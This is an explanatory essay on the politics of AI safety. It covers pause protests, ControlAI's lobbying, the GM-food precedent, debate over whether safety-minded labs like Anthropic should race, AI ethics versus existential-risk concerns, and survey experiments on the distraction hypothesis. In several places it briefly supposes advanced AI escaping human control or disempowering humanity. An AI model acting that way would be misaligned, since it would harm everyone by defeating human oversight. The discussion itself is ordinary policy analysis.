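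Another difficulty is that the public may mobilize over issues other than extinction. Irreplaceable's founders come from climate activism, civil rights groups and trade unions, and one sign at OpenAI's office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. Many of these marchers are AI populists, campaigners whose main complaint is who controls AI and who pays for it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement could use many tactics because its members agreed on one goal, to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could ever agree on one. Leicht expects the more popular causes to take over.

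Even a politician who wants to respond to public pressure can choose a less demanding measure. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a plan for voluntary guidelines on the safe use of AI agents. A voter who wants some action on AI might be content with either. Public pressure may also work too slowly. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, but that campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery itself. Many of his colleagues expect superintelligence much sooner than that.

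### What ControlAI's numbers show

The best-documented results come from ControlAI, which began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three people working on British politicians. lgonza reports that by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. That is about 94 signatures a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a small climate campaign that also sought public endorsements but relied on pressure from constituents. lgonza belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. The favorable comparisons therefore need some caution, though the signature counts are easier to trust.

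Very few of those signatures came from public pressure. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. Nearly all the others came from private briefings or direct approaches by staff. The British campaign has therefore mostly been expert advocacy with a blunter message, and it provides little evidence of what a mass movement could do.

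Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is a better example of mass campaigning. From 2005 it got around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament, and 412 members signed a motion in support. Britain passed the world's first binding national climate law in 2008. Most politicians already accepted climate change by then, though, and the campaign had well over a hundred staff and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations.

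ControlAI has put superintelligence on the political agenda. The House of Lords has held two debates on it, and in March 2026 a cross-party group proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI then drafted a bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) treats this bill and the Sanders bill as parts of one push, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. In the US, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. Its work also led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament.

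### The precedent of genetically modified food

Europe's protests against genetically modified (GM) crops show how quickly public opinion can turn against a technology. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of GM crops. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain, even though the companies behind the crops were rich and well connected and no GM disaster had happened.

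Several events set this off. In March 1996 the mad cow disease crisis broke out in Britain, just as GM crops were arriving in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists presented Dolly the cloned sheep. Both events made people suspicious of what scientists and companies were doing to nature, though neither had anything to do with GM food. Press coverage turned hostile, and activists who had been organising since the 1980s were ready to take advantage.

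The protesters also had powerful allies. Green parties sat in several governments, and farmers, consumer groups and religious groups joined the campaign. From 1997 some countries banned crops that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth pressured supermarkets; the British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crop, and the rules let them block approval across the EU, which led to a moratorium that lasted for years. By 2018 European farmers were growing only about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million.

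Anger also helped the protesters who called Monsanto, the largest GM company, "Monsatan" and argued that its actions were wrong, not merely risky. AI safety protesters have more often quoted a 10% chance of extinction and blamed an arms race, which gives people nobody to be angry with. An appeal to injustice would accuse particular executives of risking other people's lives without their consent. The sign "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" at OpenAI's office comes close, but people who would be happy with the same technology under different owners could also agree with it.

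By late 2026 the AI campaign had some of the same features. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners took an Anthropic researcher's warning to Downing Street in September, after the researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Support had also spread beyond the safety movement. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, published the petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But Sanders, Casar and Sobel are individual legislators, whereas Europe's Greens were in government.

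Other parts of the precedent fit AI badly. GM food offered shoppers slightly lower prices at best, while many people use AI every day. A pause on training would let them keep their current tools but not get the next ones. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost, and there is no comparable middleman between AI companies and their users. The AI industry is also spending more. Biotech companies spent about $140 million on lobbying in the US between 1998 and 2003, and Leading the Future started with more than two-thirds of that sum.

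The protesters were also probably wrong, since the scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are safe. Their success shows that a movement can stop a technology, but not that it will choose the right technology to stop. AI safety campaigners can reply that eminent scientists in the field share their fear, which was not true of GM food.

### If only one country stops

The biggest difference from GM food is that European governments could each keep the crops out of their own fields, but a country that banned superintelligence would still be in danger from one built elsewhere. It might also lose its lead in a technology that matters to its economy and its army. Opponents of a pause therefore say that stopping first just hands the lead to others.

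Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. PauseAI wants individual countries to pause right away but does not expect any of them to keep pausing for long unless others join, so the campaigners' main proposal is a treaty.

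A rival state might sign such an agreement out of self-interest. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary who supports ControlAI's campaign, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. This is convincing for governments that already believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but a government that thinks it could probably control the technology has good reason to want it first. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop.

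Some company heads say they would slow down if others did. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying so in early 2026. Such promises are easy to make while nobody expects the condition to be met, but they suggest that fear of rivals helps keep the race going. Verification is meant to reduce that fear. The US and China would not have to trust each other if each could count the other's chips, though Scher and colleagues admit that a secret state project might go undetected and that tracking gets harder as chips spread.

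Voters could push an American president to negotiate, but a campaign that relies on votes can't pressure China's leaders, who do not face competitive elections. Their own experts or American diplomats would have to persuade them.

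## The dispute over supporting the more cautious AI companies

Advocates who fear that a rival will build dangerous AI first also disagree about how to treat the companies. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two approaches to reducing the risk. Advocates can try to convince developers to stop advancing what AI can do, or try to keep the developers they consider most responsible in the lead. In practice, the second approach mostly means supporting Anthropic.

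The dispute intensified on 31 October 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defended a version of the second approach in *Against SURA*. He sorts the options into Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last decades, and Plan C, a fallback if the race continues. Under Plan C, safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can. Just before their AI becomes superintelligent, they pause together and use their lead for alignment research, then release the result shortly before less careful rivals catch up.

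Alexander uses "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that safety-minded companies must stop, their worried employees must quit and worried countries must restrict AI, whatever their rivals do. He complains that people who hold this view have no plan for a race that continues without them. Most people in this argument would prefer a global pause, but they disagree about how much to weaken the fallback plan for a continuing race to improve the chance of a pause.

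### How safety advocates ended up running AI companies

Until about 2023, Alexander writes, most of the movement thought a global pause had little chance and prepared for something like Plan C. By then, people from safety circles had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2022 Alexander compared the result to a world where Exxon and Greenpeace belong to one fossil fuel community and go to the same parties. He asked why safety advocates did not fight AI companies the way environmentalists fight oil companies, and argued against doing so. He reasoned that shaming would slow only the companies that could be shamed, letting those that cared less, such as Facebook, take the lead. The friendlier companies also paid for good safety teams and let them work on the newest models, and he thought a hostile campaign would have put that funding and access at risk.

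Anthropic's ties to the AI safety movement were also personal. According to Vox's *The AI industry’s civil war* (2026), the company's co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a house in the mid-2010s with Holden Karnofsky, whose grant-making organization became the movement's main funder. Daniela married Karnofsky in 2017. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community.

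Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised a record sum of over $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The day before, the Center for AI Safety led the release of the "MisAnthropic Statement", which now has more than 1,000 signatories. In the statement, which appears in the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), they accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. In 2023 the Center had persuaded heads of AI companies to sign its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

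The number of signatories is a poor measure of opinion inside the movement. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, notes that they include Beff Jezos, a leading accelerationist who wants AI to advance faster. But there is anger at Anthropic among safety advocates. More than 100 protesters, including the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the share sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

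### Why some advocates want a careful company in front

People who want a cautious company in the lead assume that someone will build advanced AI regardless. If so, advocates can affect only who builds it first and how that developer behaves. Alexander gives the example of a safety-minded company with a six-month lead, which it could spend on alignment research with help from AI systems almost capable enough to be dangerous. He calls this plan dangerous but struggles to think of a better one if there is no pause.

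Anthropic also argues that safety research needs access to the best models. Vox explains that tests on the fifth-most powerful model do little about existential risk because the most advanced systems pose the worst dangers. The company thinks it can keep its access to those systems only by building them. However, outsiders can do some of this research, and METR already tests frontier models that others built. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent testers who get much the same access as employees. Such outside testing weakens the argument for building a frontier model just to study one, though it depends on companies giving testers access.

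A leading company can also set an example, which Amodei (2026) calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

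Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but one of his critics accepts part of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Officials have good reason to listen to a company that builds the systems they want to regulate, and the company can show them that a rule is workable by following it.

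### Why others think this feeds the race

Each new safety-minded company adds a competitor to the AI race. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic may each have been right to distrust the company before them, but the result was three competitors instead of one. Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the whole field.

Some former Anthropic staff think the acceleration has outweighed the benefits of the company's caution. Shaya Zarkesh, who led its internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter on 1 December 2026. According to the summary of the letter in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic believes it must stay ahead because no other company will take the right precautions. Zarkesh argues that this belief has sped up the race and made it harder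 for companies to cooperate. Plan C needs that cooperation at the end if more than one careful company is near the front.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is equivalent to openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both cases, people say that powerful AI is dangerous and that they should build it first because they are the good guys. A Chinese company could say this just as sincerely. Buterin wants people to act in ways that would still make the world better if everyone acted like that, and racing fails this test.

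Alexander has replied that he favours bargaining. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree on one. This fairly answers the charge that he simply wants his side to win. It does not solve Buterin's problem, because until there is a bargain, each company still has the same reason to speed up.

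Much also depends on the length of the lead. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, even Alexander's six months would be far too short. Plan C makes sense mainly if advanced AI can help researchers do years of alignment work in weeks, and if they can trust its help when they most doubt that it is safe.

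### Stopping without giving up

Some critics of racing want a company to pause conditionally rather than stop for good while others continue. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier company stop its largest training runs, move the staff to alignment research and products, and resume training if others do not follow. Because the company can define the pause to suit its own teams, it is much easier to start than a pause negotiated among several companies.

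Alexander's supporters might prefer that a company promise to stop once its rivals do, since it seems to give up less that way. Irving doubts that such a promise is any easier to obtain. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had met the condition, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Lifland proposes something similar for the whole country. He wants the US to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

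Resignations are another point of dispute. Plan C needs strong alignment teams inside the leading companies, so Alexander thinks worried researchers weaken it by quitting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through the fallback. But he expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help even then, and he thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. Coxon's resignation supports him on publicity, but its effect on Anthropic's safety work is harder to judge. If a company keeps losing its most worried employees, less worried people will run it.

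### Jobs, shares and donations

Anthropic's value has fallen since its first day of trading, when it closed at about $1.76 trillion, but Nolan still puts it near $1 trillion. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, over 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Employees and early investors with shares therefore have a lot to lose from a long pause. Some of them also fund the movement's work or write about it. Vox discloses that a foundation whose main donor invested early in Anthropic funds part of its coverage, though it says its funders have no editorial input.

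Such ties could affect what people are willing to say. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* describes an employee at a top AI company who would have signed the 2025 superintelligence statement but feared for his career. This is one anecdote, and the post also warns against assuming that company money predicts anyone's views.

The evidence about contracts is firmer. Anthropic used to include non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default. *Habryka's Shortform Feed* reproduces a statement in which the company conceded that the practice conflicted with its mission, began removing the terms, and promised not to enforce them against former staff who raised safety concerns. A critical post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic backed down only after OpenAI got into trouble over similar clauses.

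Opponents can also easily attack the movement for its industry ties. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a venture capitalist, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries similarly about political money that flows too narrowly and visibly.

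In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. But people can sincerely believe in the danger and still judge their own employer too kindly. The survey shows that independent experts share the worry, but not whether they would trust Anthropic to win the race.

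### What the companies have done and what they have promised

Anthropic helped write AI safety laws in New York and California and has tried to defend them, Vox reports, while top OpenAI investors have financed candidates who want a federal law to override such rules. But Anthropic's record is mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says that a federal bill Anthropic drafted would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than nothing. According to *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic*, the company first opposed important safety legislation in California and then supported it only weakly. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, claims that in private Anthropic's lobbyists say much the same about existential risk as OpenAI's, though this is difficult to check from outside.

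In other decisions, Anthropic kept to its principles even though doing so hurt its business. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration put it on a national security blacklist. The Pentagon then reached an agreement with Anthropic's rival OpenAI, apparently to fill the gap.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to understand and control them. It cited competitive pressure, government inaction and rivals that had not adopted all of its practices. This is probably the most telling evidence, because Plan C depends on a similar promise being kept under far greater pressure.

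Company leaders' public statements have since become more cautious. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes company leaders asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field because they think they cannot safely slow down alone. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

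Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei has also delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model until at least January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it relies too little on an agreement with China.

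### Evidence that would separate the two views

One way to test whether rivals copy a careful leader is to see whether they adopt embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them first, and Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps for the industry. Six AI companies signed the accord in October, according to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. The signings are only weak evidence that rivals copied Anthropic, because the government was involved and signing an accord is easier than giving evaluators access. It would be stronger evidence if rivals gave evaluators the same access as Anthropic before any law required it. If Amodei is right about hiring, companies that compete with Anthropic for staff should do this sooner than those that don't.

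The race also shows signs of speeding up. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, cite METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year. Much of the increase came from AI speeding up the company's own development, so it does not prove that anyone chose to race harder. But it means a month's lead now covers more progress than it did a year ago, for Anthropic and possibly for the rivals behind it.

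Anthropic's delay is a more direct test. If OpenAI and Google postpone comparable training runs, that will support both Irving's case for stopping first and Amodei's belief in leading by example. If they use the time to overtake Anthropic, that will support Alexander's warning about stopping alone and weaken the case for the Race to the Top. To distinguish Irving's view from Amodei's, researchers would need to know whether rivals responded to the pause itself or to a leading company making it. A similar pause by a company further behind would help to show which.

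## The case for putting present harms first

Many critics of the AI companies object to what the industry is already doing, so they don't much care which company builds superintelligence first. AI ethics researchers think warnings of extinction make it harder to deal with harms such as discrimination and surveillance. AI populists think voters care most about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. Both groups want governments to restrain the same companies, but for different reasons and often on behalf of different people.

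### What AI ethics researchers object to

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers who were already trying to reduce AI's harm to society. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, they complained that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing to people. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security that sides with them, gives several examples: police and courts disproportionately arrest and punish people of colour, hiring systems mark down résumés that sound feminine, and contractors in Kenya did traumatic work for OpenAI for low pay.

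These researchers also think that talk of extinction flatters the companies, because a firm that warns its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product will be. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument, comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and saying they encourage investment and weaken the case for regulation. Price (2024) quotes the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* in order to attack it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her, also sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI.

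The suspicion has lasted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed up development, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. But it also says there is reason to listen to the companies, because they work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The survey of researchers that Alexander cites suggests that the companies didn't invent the danger, but it doesn't rule out that they profit from talking about it.

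The two fields also disagree about why AI does harm. As *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* explains, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the wider social system, which passes old inequalities on to the machine. A hiring system could do exactly what its owner wanted and still discriminate, so better control over AI would not remove the harm. Critics of the safety movement fear "deferred justice", in which people harmed by AI today must wait for fair treatment until a speculative future risk has been dealt with.

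Price replies that, in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has perhaps three serious accidents a year among about 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity. By this standard, *Nature* would have needed overwhelming evidence to dismiss the danger. Someone could abuse the rule to block anything by imagining a big enough catastrophe, but Price answers that experts' probability estimates for AI are far from tiny.

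Price is right that a speculative risk can still deserve attention, but his rule alone doesn't determine how to divide a budget, which also depends on how much good the money would do. It is easier to see how to fix a biased hiring tool than how to control a machine nobody has built. Price himself wants a single community to work on both kinds of risk.

### What AI populists want

Gage (2026) writes in *The AI factions* that AI populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. The journalist Jasmine Sun writes in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) that they see AI as an elite political project to resist. They therefore don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are a little safer. More thorough safety testing would not satisfy them either, since the same people would still own the models.

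Populists come from both the left and the right. The New Republic, on the left, calls AI fundamentally harmful to American society and says the biggest harm is to jobs. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes right-wing populists who also worry about workers, an unaccountable elite, and AI's effects on families and children. They have clearer ideas about limiting children's access to chatbots than about protecting jobs, which is an awkward subject for Republicans.

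Some evidence supports their claim to know what moves voters. The cost of electricity, which many people link to data centres, helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Spotlight PA (2026) reports that at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, stalled or failed in the first three months of 2026. Voters then opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that November. Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* cites the campaign group's own poll with Morning Consult, in which 69% of Americans expected AI to reduce or eliminate job opportunities and 63% expected it to expose young people to harmful content.

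Data centres may attract so much anger partly because people can do something about them. Sun points out that most people know nobody at an AI company and have no real say in what it builds, so they use whatever leverage they can find. Her friends in the industry complain that local bans just send construction to other countries. She thinks they are probably right but missing the point.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats these disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. If so, cheaper electricity would not end the opposition. The experts Spotlight PA consulted put more weight on local grievances, such as bills, water, noise and tax breaks, though they also mention distrust of technology companies. Developers could settle some of those grievances with money or by choosing better sites. The same experts say it is too soon to know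 whether the anger will last.

An earlier edition of Gage's guide describes a more deliberate strategy, in which organisers treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real problems and as a way to bring people into a larger campaign against concentrated wealth and power. They hope slowing data centre construction will make room for broader rules. But some populists think this is the wrong fight, and building unions want the construction jobs.

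The populists' priorities overlap only partly with those of AI ethics. Most voters care about their bills and jobs, but a system that wrongly flags members of a small minority may never decide an election. Gage finds that AI ethics has influence but spends nothing on politics, while populist groups put money into the 2026 elections. The factions also use the same words differently. The safety movement uses "accountability" to mean testing models, while populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas.

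Sun thinks the safety movement brought some of this trouble on itself. She writes in jasmi.news that when she told safety people in early 2025 she was interested in AI's effects on labour, they brushed her off with "I don't worry much about short-term harms." Some safety organisations have since sought unlikely allies in support of a pause. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Sun, says the safety community is now split over whether populist causes could distract from the biggest risks.

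### The distraction hypothesis as an argument

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that warnings of existential risk draw attention away from harms AI does now. People usually assert it in opinion pieces and interviews, so Swoboda and colleagues collected several versions and turned them into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
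   - it lets technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
   - it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

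The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues think the premises are largely unsupported. One of these colleagues, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral, but readers can check each step of their reasoning.

**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this growth, and think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. That is plausible for 2023, but they leave out that people worried about AI had already helped found and fund the leading companies. The evidence that such fear increases investment is therefore stronger than they suggest, though this earlier money came years before most of the public had heard of the danger.

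Executives are prominent in the debate about extinction risk from AI, but many academics and campaigners also signed the 2023 extinction statement. Tobacco and energy executives were influential too, though they usually played risks down. This suggests that AI executives owe their influence mostly to money and power, and would have it even if nobody talked about extinction.

In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues found limited evidence that companies were steering discussion towards future risks. They note that Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Their case has looked weaker since autumn 2026, when the heads of several AI companies publicly warned about future systems. But Amodei was also asking for legislation and outside audits, whereas critics had predicted that companies would use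 such warnings to avoid regulation.

The governor of California vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the largest models, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples suggest that politicians can act on present harms while others warn of extinction, but we can't tell from them whether politicians would have done more without the warnings.

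Even if all four effects were real, they would cause distraction only if attention to one danger reduced attention to the other. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics, as measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritise cleaning the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve nothing.

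### Three experiments with news headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the hypothesis on ordinary people. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later, and nobody took part twice.

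Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

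Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

- **capability**, or how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it;
- **likelihood**, or how likely the outcome is within ten years;
- **impact**, or how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The February experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they measured those two separately in May and all three in June. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The figure in brackets is the P value, the probability of a result at least that large by chance alone, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the P value is below 0.05.

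| Rating | First experiment to measure it | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 in February (under 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (under 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

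The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe. Most of their ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, and the only clearly significant change in those ratings, in February, was an increase. If the distraction hypothesis were true of these readers, the ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the impact rating in May, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not reappear in June, when there were thousands more participants. Chance is probably the best explanation, but the June experiment also differed from the May one in that it included no Britons and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. In the body of the article, Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

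People were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In June they rated existential risks well below immediate ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated both about equally for impact, which is strange if they were imagining the end of humanity. Perhaps many did not take the scenario literally, or a ten-point scale is too narrow to separate it from lesser harms.

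### What the experiments leave open

Survey participants can give two dangers high ratings without having to choose between them, unlike someone with a fixed budget or a legislator with time for one bill. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks and to sign a petition, but their published test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor substitute for years of news coverage, and all three experiments took place long before the surge of attention in September 2026.

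The argument that concern about distant risks distracts from present harms is stronger for specialists and funders than for newspaper readers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This produced trained people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A computer scientist who accepted a safety grant might otherwise have worked on discrimination, and an official who learned about AI from safety advocates might have learned about it from someone else.

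Whether AI safety took resources from ethics research depends on where the money and people would otherwise have gone. Much of the safety funding came from effective altruists, who might have given it to fight extreme poverty if they hadn't funded safety, so a safety grant isn't necessarily a loss to AI ethics. The effect on careers is harder to judge because the two fields recruit from some of the same computer science departments.

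Government time is probably the scarcest resource. Gage writes that the two camps compete for regulators' attention, but testing this claim properly would require comparing what agencies and committees worked on before and after the warnings of 2023. The comparison would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk.

### Policies both sides could support

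Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, think the quarrel mostly helps the companies' lobbyists. They point to a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together under the heading "The Enemy". Instead of asking the two camps to agree about the future, they suggest policies that each could support for its own reasons:

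- better pay and faster hiring for AI experts in government;
- more research on how to measure AI's abilities and risks, because current tests are not standardised and companies can pick the flattering ones;
- independent audits, perhaps starting with the AI systems that federal agencies buy;
- a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government investigators, as aviation has;
- a duty to disclose information such as training data, internal test results and how a company manages risk;
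- clear liability for developers whose AI is unreasonably dangerous.

This list is sensible, because an auditor checking a model for racial bias and one checking whether it would help someone make a bioweapon both need legal access to the model and reliable tests. But these measures offer AI populists much less, since none would directly protect a job, lower an electricity bill or change who owns the companies.

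### How far apart the two research fields are

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write papers together. For *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve major conferences from 2020 to 2025. They then mapped who had written with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

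Connections between the fields also depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. Most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, since the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which is better evidence that the fields are separate.

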